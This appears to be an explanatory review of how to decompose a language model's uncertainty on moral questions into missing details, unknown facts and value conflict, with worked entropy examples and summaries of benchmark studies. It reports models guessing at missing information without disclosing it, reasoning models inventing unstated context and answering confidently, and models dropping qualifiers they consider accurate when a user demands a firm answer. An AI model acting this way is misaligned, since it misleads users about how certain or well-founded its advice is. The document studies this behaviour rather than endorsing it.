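For an unknown fact, they can ask each judge how likely it is and, as with the grandmother, what their verdict would be if the man was dangerous. The wording needs care because a claim phrased as a fact can also depend on values. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* gives the example of "the Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction", which depends partly on how much someone values freedom against public health. "How likely is it that he would have tried to meet her alone?" is therefore a better question than "Was he a threat?"

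When judges have the same details and are asked to suppose the same facts, any remaining disagreement is an upper limit on value conflict, because some judges will have been careless, some will not have believed the supposition, and some may mean different things by "wrong".

Reading people's explanations is cheaper than running new surveys. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) coded the values that people and language models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on moral dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, but the same ten made up only 35.2% of people's. Counting verdicts alone would not show this difference. *Why They Disagree* (2025) looked for where opposing arguments diverged in three debates about AI risk, and found that differences over values were never the largest source of conflict.

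Speakers often leave their values implicit, an objection that *Why They Disagree* addresses by trying to recover unstated premises. Assumed details are probably even harder to recover this way. A judge who pictured a ten-year-old has little reason to mention the child's age, because to that judge it was part of the story.

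## Splitting a model's uncertainty by source

Researchers often can't recover what human judges assumed about a missing detail, but they can supply that detail to a language model. They can add "she is 8" to the parent's question, then "she is 15" instead, and record how often the model answers "wrong" each time. The difference shows how much of the model's uncertainty came from the missing age. Several research groups have built methods on this idea, mostly for factual questions.

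### The parent's question in bits

Let $V$ be the verdict, $D$ the missing detail (the daughter's age), $F$ the unknown fact (whether the stranger is dangerous) and $s$ the scenario as the parent describes it. The chain rule of entropy, a standard identity in information theory, gives

$$H(V \mid s) = I(V;D \mid s) + I(V;F \mid s,D) + H(V \mid s,D,F)$$

The left side is the entropy of the verdict on the question as asked. $I$ stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the average reduction in the judge's uncertainty from learning the daughter's age, and the second is the further reduction from then learning about the man. The last term is the entropy that remains when the judge knows both, and any value conflict will show up there. The formula is an illustration based on the chain rule, and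 researchers have not adopted it as a measure of moral ambiguity.

Suppose the daughter is equally likely to be 8 or 15, and the man is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous whatever her age.

| Daughter's age | The man | Chance of this case | Share saying "wrong" | Entropy of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Harmless or dangerous | 1/2 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 15 | Harmless | 1/4 | 100% | 0 bits |
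| 15 | Dangerous | 1/4 | 50% | 1 bit |

Overall, 37.5% of verdicts are "wrong", which gives an entropy of 0.954 bits. If the parent says she is 8, no uncertainty is left. If the parent says 15, the share rises to 75% and 0.811 bits are left. The average of the two is 0.406 bits, so her age accounts for 0.549 bits of the original uncertainty. Learning about the man would then lower the average to 0.250 bits, so the danger accounts for 0.156 bits and value conflict for the remaining 0.250.

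By this measure, asking her age removes more than half the uncertainty on average. The answer "8" removes all of it, but "15" removes only 0.143 bits and leaves most of the original uncertainty.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the judge first learns whether the man is dangerous. If he is harmless, half the verdicts are "wrong", and if he is dangerous, a quarter are. That leaves 0.906 bits of uncertainty on average, so the danger now accounts for only 0.049 bits and the age for 0.656. The danger affects the verdict only if the daughter is 15, so learning about it reduces the uncertainty only slightly until the judge knows her age. Once the judge knows both facts, 0.250 bits remain, whichever fact came first.

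In a conversation, it makes sense to put the age first, because the parent can supply it immediately and nobody can yet say whether the man is dangerous. But two missing details have no such natural order. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) therefore averages over every possible order. The average is a Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff fairly among players. Here it gives 0.602 bits to the age and 0.102 to the danger, which add up to the 0.704 bits that the two explain together. Measuring each one only after the other is known would give 0.656 and 0.156, which add up to more than 0.704.

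Their system, ShaQ, applies this to ambiguous phrases. On AmbiEnt, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, it ranked an ambiguous item above a clear one 77.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A version that measured each phrase only after clarifying the others scored 49.0%. ShaQ can also show what to ask about. In one simulated medical interview, it flagged a patient's phrase "pretty dark", and the doctor's next question was whether there was blood in the phlegm.

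### What else ends up in the remainder

The last term can include random error in the model's answers as well as value conflict. Suppose everyone agrees once they know the daughter's age and the danger, but the model gives the opposite verdict at random in 10% of its answers. The last term would then be 0.469 bits, nearly twice the figure in the example, even though there is no value conflict.

The remainder also includes uncertainty from gaps in what the model learned about morality. A model might output "wrong" half the time for the 15-year-old in danger because it learned little about such cases in training, even if nearly all people would agree on the verdict. Comparing its verdicts with human ones would reveal this, and the prediction layer in SCRUPLES was an attempt to separate this uncertainty from a confident prediction that people are divided. Uncertainty about details that nobody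 thought to vary is also part of the remainder. A researcher who asked about the danger but didn't think of the daughter's age would find 0.906 bits left over and might conclude that the question was almost entirely about values.

The split can also hide a value conflict. Suppose a model always sides with the parent when the man is dangerous, although people are evenly divided. Its total entropy is 0.811 bits, of which the age accounts for 0.311 and the danger for the other 0.500. That leaves nothing for the value conflict, and the unknown fact looks three times as important as before. This error is probably common, since the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave much more uniform answers than people did.

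### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question and remains however well a model learns. For example, even a perfectly informed model can't identify "the president of this country" unless the country is specified. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, such as uncertainty about what 2 + 3 equals.

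By that test, all three difficulties in the parent's question are mainly aleatoric. More training might improve a model's estimate of the danger, but it wouldn't reveal this daughter's age, show how this man will behave, or make people agree about privacy. The usual division therefore groups together three problems that need different replies, and separates them only from gaps in what the model has learned.

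The division is also less clear than it looks. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), machine learning researchers adopted it with reducibility as the criterion for epistemic uncertainty. The paper disputes that criterion and cites work on very large networks in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The data can then determine the function completely and still leave the parameters uncertain. A more practical problem for chatbots is that the parent can remove the supposedly irreducible uncertainty about the daughter's age by telling the chatbot how old she is.

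*Position* (2025), a paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, lists contradictory definitions of aleatoric uncertainty. One defines it as the error that the best model of a given type would still make with unlimited data. Another excludes errors caused by that type of model being too simple. A program that only counts words can't distinguish "the stranger threatened the daughter" from "the daughter threatened the stranger", so the resulting errors would be aleatoric under the first definition but not the second. The paper concludes that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't suit conversations with language models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews similar arguments, including a proposal to treat underspecification as a separate category from gaps in a model's knowledge.

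The standard way to estimate the two parts is to train several versions of a model, $\Theta$, and compare their predictions. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the identity behind it:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y;\Theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the versions' predictions, which researchers treat as aleatoric uncertainty. The second, mutual information, is the disagreement between versions, which they treat as epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. For example, if five versions have learned nothing about a moral question and each puts 50% on "wrong", they don't disagree, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

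### Clarification ensembling

Training several versions of a large language model is expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, kept the model fixed and varied the question. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US."
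2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The researchers compare the entropy of all the answers pooled together with the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question.

If $x$ is the question, $C$ the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the split is

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\,[H(Y \mid x,C)]$$

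The formula has the same form as the one for several versions of a model, but the labels are reversed. Disagreement counts as aleatoric because it comes from different readings of the question. Hou and colleagues say the second term can be taken as epistemic only if all aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question, and they acknowledge that even this departs from the usual definition. Moral questions don't meet that condition whenever people disagree about values.

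If the clarifications covered only the daughter's age, the parent's question would split into 0.549 bits of ambiguity and 0.406 bits from the value conflict and the uncertainty about whether the man is dangerous. But a model writing clarifications might also propose "the man turned out to be dangerous". If it varied both facts, the ambiguity term would rise to 0.704 bits, and a chatbot that treated ambiguity as a reason to ask might ask the parent something they can't answer. To separate missing details from unknown facts, somebody has to label each clarification by whether the asker could supply it.

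Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear. The method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for ordinary entropy. The figure rose to 89.8% when the dataset's own clarifications replaced the generated ones, so generating the right clarifications is much of the difficulty. Similarly, GPT-2 XL was worse at writing weakeners than RoBERTa was at recognising them. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer methods still start from this design.

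### Measuring interpretations without answers

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second step is unnecessary and can mislead. If each reading of a question has its own definite answer, the spread of answers only repeats the spread of readings. If the model doesn't know the answers, it may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which looks like ambiguity but isn't.

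Their method generates clarifications, merges those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the resulting interpretations. In one variant, a language model also estimates how likely each interpretation is. Across three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, this variant ranked ambiguous items above clear ones 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. Most of the gain came from questions about databases, and the two approaches performed almost equally on AmbigQA. The new methods also generated 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

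This shortcut is less suitable for moral verdicts. If the daughter is equally likely to be 8 or 15, and her phone is equally likely to be an iPhone or an Android phone, each missing detail gives the interpretations one bit of entropy. We can only tell from the verdicts that her age accounts for 0.549 bits of the uncertainty and the make of her phone for none. There are also far more ways to fill in a moral scenario than there are verdicts, so different readings will often lead to the same verdict.

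Nahum and colleagues argue that differences in interpretation should count as ambiguity even when they don't affect the immediate answer. They call this latent ambiguity. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer to a follow-up question could depend on which was meant. Similarly, a parent who reads their child's messages might be in the wrong whether the child is 17 or 25, but need different advice in each case about what to do next.

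The warning about hidden ambiguity also applies to verdicts. A model with an overly strict rule might answer "wrong" at every age, which would make age seem irrelevant. A sensible approach would use interpretations to list the possible missing details and human verdicts to find out which ones matter.

### Paraphrases, retraining and sampling

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose a different three-way split, into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. Decoding is the step in which a model chooses words from its predicted probabilities, usually with some randomness. The researchers vary one source at a time and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

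The score for input ambiguity comes from the model's answers to five paraphrases of a question, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. The score for knowledge gaps comes from five lightly retrained copies of the model, which all answer the original wording. The score for decoding randomness comes from one model answering the original wording five times with random sampling. Taparia and colleagues say these scores don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question can also make random sampling more variable.

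They tested how well each score ranked wrong answers above correct ones. On TriviaQA, the input score did so 76.1% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, and the decoding score 63.6%. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, the decoding score did slightly better than the input score, at 73.1% against 70.5%. The knowledge score was no better than guessing for either model, perhaps because the five copies came from the same original and shared its gaps in knowledge. On school mathematics problems, the best score reached only 59.8%.

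The term "input ambiguity" is too broad for this score, which measures sensitivity to wording. The paraphrases are supposed to preserve the question's meaning, so a paraphrase of "I read my daughter's messages" still leaves out her age. A model that always answers as if she were a teenager could give the same verdict on all five paraphrases and score zero. The score is still useful because wording sensitivity and random sampling are two of the sources of noise in the remainder, and a researcher could estimate the size of both before attributing the rest to values.

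### When one score has to cover several sources

Most uncertainty methods produce a single number without separating the sources of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tests how such numbers behave when uncertainty has more than one source. It introduces 539 matched triplets of factual questions. In each triplet, one version has a single correct answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it.

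They began with questions that had a list of correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question twice, first so that only one answer fitted, then so that any answer on the list would do, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It then made an ambiguous version by removing a key detail from the single-answer question, for example by changing a named region to "that region". Graduate students checked 592 candidates of each type and edited 218 of the ambiguous questions, 67 of the single-answer ones and 48 of the multiple-answer ones. GPT-5 had often removed so much that it left only an empty question, such as "Who said that?"

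Five models answered the questions: three small open ones, the larger Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or otherwise declined to commit itself. The researchers then applied 16 uncertainty methods and scored each by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a method identifies answers worth discarding. Answers go in order of uncertainty, the most uncertain first, while the researchers track the accuracy of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under that accuracy curve, up to the point where 75% of answers are gone, the ratio is

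$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The ideal order discards every wrong answer first. A method that matches it scores 1, and one no better than random scores 0. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. Random discarding leaves the expected accuracy at 75%. The ideal order removes the wrong answer first, so accuracy is 100% after each of three discards, a total gain of 0.75 over random. A method that removes the wrong answer second has accuracies of 67%, 100% and 100%, a total gain of about 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.75 gives a ratio of about 0.56, using these sums in place of areas.

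The table shows average ratios across the five models. Semantic entropy measures the spread of repeated answers after grouping them by meaning, and semantic density measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to its main answer. Sequence probability uses the probability of the answer's exact wording, and consistency measures agreement between repeated answers. Verbalised confidence is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct.

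| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

All 16 methods did worse on average whenever the questions introduced a second source of uncertainty. The performance of verbalised confidence fell most with multiple valid answers, dropping from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some individual results improved, such as semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose slightly from 0.611 to 0.640 when several answers were valid. The figures for GPT-4.1 are less reliable because it got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong, so its ratio depends on where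 a method ranks those few errors.

The two added sources, multiple correct answers and ambiguous questions, distort uncertainty scores in opposite directions. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and a model spreads its probability evenly, each answer gets $1/N$, and a probability-based method reports an uncertainty of $\log N$. The model appears ignorant even though all its answers are correct. On ambiguous questions, models tended to pick one reading and answer it consistently, so uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

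Llama 3.1 8B responded to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions with a request for clarification or a noncommittal answer, and Qwen 2.5 14B did so for 0.7%. The other three models, including GPT-4.1, never did either. Goloburda and colleagues describe this as uninstructed behaviour, but they told the models to reply in one short sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages questions. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

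*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) found that the entropy of models' repeated answers rose as researchers removed more of the relevant information, but the models' confidence did not track this change. A rise in entropy could therefore help detect a missing detail, but a researcher who sees only the entropy value can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from a missing detail or another source.

### How far the factual categories fit moral questions

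An ambiguous factual question closely resembles a moral question with a missing detail, since the asker can resolve either by saying what they meant or left out. A gap in a model's knowledge is a weaker match for an unknown fact in a moral question, and is more like the model's own moral ignorance. When a model doesn't know who won a battle, somebody else does, and the model could look up the answer. It couldn't look up whether the man writing to the daughter is dangerous.

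A question with several correct answers is a poor analogy for value conflict. If a model is asked to name a desert animal, "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct, so it can give either with full confidence. But the same act can't be both wrong and permissible. The desert-animal question is more like the moral request "Suggest one way to apologise to my daughter", which has many good answers and need not involve any conflict.

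Questions with conflicting evidence come closer to value conflict. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes a small set of these questions, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and counts both "yes" and "no" as valid answers. That dispute is partly about facts and partly about how much the collapse of Roman institutions should weigh against achievements elsewhere. Six uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B ranked the contested questions above the others only 50% to 57% of the time. This is weak evidence, from a small model and about 100 questions, but it suggests that a high score is a poor sign of conflict.

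### Entropy on trolley problems

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) applied an entropy split to moral choices. They gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. The dilemmas covered nine dimensions, such as age, number of people, and whether the car swerves or continues ahead, with 1,000 scenarios for each. The researchers started each reply with "Case" and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2".

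If $p$ is the probability of one choice in a scenario $X$, their split is

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The averages are taken over different scenarios. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain a model's choice is within a single scenario, on average, and mutual information measures how much the choice depends on the scenario. Suppose a model always spares the younger group, which means choosing Case 1 in half the scenarios and Case 2 in the rest. Its total entropy is one bit, all of it mutual information, because its choice in each scenario is certain. A model that is equally likely to choose either case in every scenario also has a total entropy of one bit, but all of it is conditional entropy.

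So mutual information here doesn't measure missing details, even though the same symbol stands for them in the split of the parent's question. Conditional entropy comes closest to measuring the moral difficulty of a case, but it combines all the sources of uncertainty. A model's uncertainty might come from missing details about who the pedestrians are, uncertainty about whether the crash would kill them, conflict between their claims, or confusion about the task. Kwon and colleagues didn't vary any of these within a scenario.

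Confidence also depended more on the model than on the dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were less so, regardless of the scenario. People strongly preferred saving more lives but were far less sure whether the car should swerve or continue, while most models were about equally confident on both. The models' entropy is therefore a poor guide to which choices people find hard.

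The researchers then used dropout, which randomly disables some of the connections a model uses to relate words to one another. With 10% dropout, the choices of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. The researchers measured closeness by the distance between the two sets of preferences across the nine dimensions, which fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama 3.1 70B. Total entropy and mutual information both rose, and models with larger increases in mutual information tended to improve more.

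Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of reducing overconfidence, but conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were no more uncertain about individual scenarios. The numbers would also fit if dropout weakened a tendency to pick the first option. Suppose this tendency leads a model to give Case 1 a probability of 90% in every scenario. Its total entropy is 0.469 bits and its mutual information is zero. If dropout made the model's choices depend on who was in the road, so that it gave Case 1 90% in half the scenarios and 10% in the other half, its total entropy would rise to one bit, but its conditional entropy would stay at 0.469 bits. Swapping the order of the two cases in each scenario, with and without dropout, would test this explanation.

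## Whether language models respond differently to the three sources

A parent who asks a chatbot about the messages sees its reply but not the entropy of its possible verdicts. In such replies, models may confuse the three sources of ambiguity and hedge on all of them. If so, they should hedge about equally often whether a detail is missing, a fact is unknown or values conflict. They should rarely ask a question, even when the parent could supply what is missing. They should also give the same "it depends" when the facts are agreed as when a fact is missing.

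A rival view is that models commit to an answer too readily in all three cases. Both views predict that models will ask few questions, so a low rate of asking can't show which is right. They differ on what models do instead of asking.

| The parent's question | If models always hedge | If models always commit | If models respond to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age missing | "It depends" | A verdict that assumes an age | "How old is she?" |
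| Danger unknown | "It depends" | A verdict that assumes he is dangerous, or that he is harmless | A verdict for each possibility |
| Facts agreed | "It depends" | A verdict for one side | The case for each side, and why people weigh them differently |

A direct test would give models all three versions of many such stories, plus a complete and uncontroversial version of each, and count how often the models ask questions, hedge and take sides. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The matched triplets that Goloburda and colleagues built come closest, but they are factual questions and include no value conflicts. The evidence therefore comes from partial tests, most of them on questions unrelated to morality.

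### Asking when a detail is missing

In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one that didn't identify the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and 1.7% of the complete ones. On the remaining incomplete questions they guessed, usually without saying so. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, about the same share as for complete ones (22.3%).

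Those two hedging rates seem to support the first prediction, but they cover only wrong answers. Among correct answers, the models hedged 16.4% of the time when the question was incomplete and 8.2% when it was complete. Overall, they hedged about 22% of their attempts at incomplete questions and 14% at complete ones. Hedging rose somewhat when a detail was missing, but more than three-quarters of the guesses still had no hedge, which looks more like guessing without saying so than excessive caution.

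The set-up may have discouraged questions, since the models were told to answer "accurately and concisely" and did little or no reasoning first. But other studies have found much lower rates of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most of the models identified roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but the models nearly always answered when simply given the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, though on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

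Su and Cardie also tried supplying relevant Wikipedia passages. These raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. The passages also didn't help the models recognise ambiguity, and mostly made them more likely to call a question clear. A parent's long story might similarly make a question look answerable without giving the daughter's age, though nobody seems to have tested this.

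The proposed cause is training. Developers train models to produce replies that people rate as helpful. If raters prefer direct answers, a model will learn to answer even when it could have identified the ambiguity. This explanation is plausible, but Su and Cardie did not test it.

The word "knowing" in their title may also overstate what the models can do. Most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and without the passages several classified fewer than half of the clear questions correctly. If a model calls 70% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 60% of clear ones, its answer is little evidence of whether a question is ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite problem, classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

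The difference between asking 34% of the time and 5% is probably due largely to how noticeable the missing information is. "This chief" obviously refers to someone not named in the question. "Who played Annie?", one of Su and Cardie's examples, seems complete unless the reader knows that there are several film versions. "I read my daughter's messages. Was that wrong?" is more like the question about Annie, because a reader can easily picture a teenager and never notice that the daughter's age is missing.

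The limited evidence from moral questions fits this. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, models rarely answered "not enough info", even though it was an option. Yet when Kilov and colleagues asked models what else might be relevant to a moral story, the models did at least as well as lay people. Nobody has tested the same models on the same moral stories with and without that question, which would show how much of the difference comes from being asked.

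### Unknown answers, missing context and subjective questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the sources. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer outright, grouped by the reason why. Four of the six groups resemble the sources of moral ambiguity. The other two cover false premises and events after a model's training. The table gives recall for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Recall is the share of these questions on which the model abstained, or did not give a straight answer.

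| Type of question | Closest source | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Unknown fact | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 0.79 |
| Underspecified context | Missing detail | A medical question without the patient's details | 0.69 |
| Underspecified intent | Missing detail | When did "we" last miss the basketball tournament? | 0.82 |
| Subjective | Value conflict | MoralChoice's high-ambiguity dilemmas | 0.73 |

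These rates are fairly close together, but the models weren't abstaining indiscriminately. When they did abstain, they were usually right to, and on most of the datasets, most models rarely abstained on a question that had an answer.

Recall also varied widely within a single type. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the underspecified questions by deleting the context from ordinary test questions. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of those based on school arithmetic, but only 53% of those based on graduate-level science. Across the leading models, recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on the medical questions. The medical questions were multiple-choice, which may have encouraged the models to pick an option. The presentation of a question can evidently affect recall as much as the source of its difficulty.

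Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models handle questions with unknown answers well but do poorly on the other types. This is some evidence that models respond differently depending on the source of ambiguity, but the finding may not extend to unknown facts in everyday moral questions. The host of the 2050 Olympics is obviously unknown, whereas it is easy to guess why a friend hasn't repaid a loan. When Yuan and colleagues tested models on cases like the loan, the advice usually assumed one reading of the situation.

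A larger limitation is that the benchmark counts asking for clarification, saying that nobody knows, adding caveats and presenting several perspectives all as abstention. "How old is she?" and "it depends" would both count. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model avoided a straight answer when one was inappropriate, but not whether it gave the right kind of reply instead.

Training models to reason at length before answering made them abstain less. Average recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version trained to reason, and from 0.71 to 0.43 for a similar pair based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. In some cases the models invented the missing context and answered as if it had been given. For example, a model might consider the daughter's age in its reasoning, assume she is fifteen, and then give the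 parent a confident verdict.

### Naming the source when asked

A model that can't identify why it is uncertain is unlikely to choose the right reply. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the reason, using more than 3,500 factual and mathematical questions. Each of 18 models had to answer, say that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or say that the question was fine but beyond its abilities.

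They scored each label with an F1 score. Let $R$ be the share of questions deserving a label that received it, and $W$ the share of the other group that received it wrongly. The two groups are the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the model failed to get right. Then

$$P = \frac{R}{R+W}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that labels every question incomplete has $R$ and $W$ both equal to 1, so $P$ is 0.5. It scores 67% for spotting incomplete questions, although it treats every question the same way, and zero for admitting its own limits. The last row of the table shows this baseline.

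| Model | Factual: question incomplete | Factual: own limits | Maths: question incomplete | Maths: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Always "incomplete" | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

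Claude Sonnet 4 clearly distinguished the two in mathematics. On factual questions, though, a score of around 70% for identifying incomplete questions is much less impressive than it looks. In mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3 got almost the same pair of scores as a model that always labels the question incomplete. Ren and colleagues suggest that training models to solve problems leads them to treat problems as solvable, so they label a question incomplete when they can't find a solution.

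The two labels don't correspond neatly to the three sources. "Beyond my abilities" means somebody else could answer, which isn't true of the stranger's intentions. The other label covers any question without a unique objective answer, so a model could correctly apply it to all three versions of the parent's question and still give the wrong kind of reply. Even so, the results suggest that some models can distinguish some sources of uncertainty, at least when the instructions list the options.

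### Contested questions

Hedging depends on the type of question. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a study by a high-school student, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 objective questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether social media should be regulated. Each question came in three forms: plain, with an invitation to add caveats, and with a demand for a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in all 900 replies from 0 to 4.

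| Type of question | Caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

In the plain form, the models hedged far more on subjective questions than on objective ones. This doesn't show whether they respond differently to the three sources, because the subjective questions mix them. For example, whether remote work is better than office work depends on the job, which the question leaves out. Whether social media should be regulated depends partly on effects that nobody knows for certain and partly on how much people value free expression.

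Models dropped most of their hedging when users demanded a straight answer, even though the demand changed neither the facts nor anybody's values. A parent who writes "just tell me if I was wrong" may therefore get a firm verdict on a question that the same model would otherwise have treated as contested. In one reply, Claude wrote that eating meat was unethical, then added that it had left out the qualifiers at the user's request and that doing so was misleading.

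The demand was an instruction as well as a change of tone, so the drop partly shows that models follow instructions. The scoring was also rough. A human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 67 of 100 replies, though the two scores were within one point of each other on 92.

A model's response also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled questions that people disagree on, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies, and put them to five models in different roles. As answer generators, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they compared or scored short arguments for the two sides. In debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

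The models were generally most neutral when generating answers, especially on controversial questions, matters of taste and unsolved problems. All of them became less neutral when they compared two arguments directly. Debates also made nearly all of them less neutral on moral dilemmas, and the judges often sided with the option that saved more lives. When the models scored each argument separately, some became more neutral on moral dilemmas and others became less neutral.

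Radharapu and colleagues say the answer generators' neutrality may be only a facade. But a judge who prefers one of two essays may simply think it is better written, even while believing that privacy and safety are evenly balanced in the parent's case. An early trial with GPT-4o gives clearer evidence that the neutrality is shallow, since the model often picked a side when it had no explicit neutral option.

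Comparing two studies of life-and-death choices shows the same pattern. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) examined when models escalate a decision, meaning they hand it over instead of making it themselves. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should hit, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 97.7% of cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, however, Llama 3.3 never used the option to flip a coin between two patients.

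The tasks differ, and a model that escalates isn't necessarily undecided. It might have a clear view about whom the car should spare and still think that a person should decide. Near-universal escalation also doesn't show that a model can tell hard dilemmas from easy ones. But the contrast makes it hard to argue that models always pick a side when values conflict. Whether they do seems to depend largely on what alternatives the format offers.

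### Advice when people agree

If models hedge because they are uncertain, they should hedge less when the right advice is clear. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested this with 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum. Of these studies, it is the closest to ordinary moral advice, because the models received only the text of each post, without answer options or instructions.

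Van Nuenen compared four models' replies with the top-voted human comment using a "leave ratio", which is the share of words about leaving, such as "leave" and "break up", among all words about leaving or staying. Words about staying include "communicate" and "compromise". He also selected 153 posts on which at least 70% of the human comments used the language of leaving. Many of these posts were about controlling partners or infidelity.

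| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

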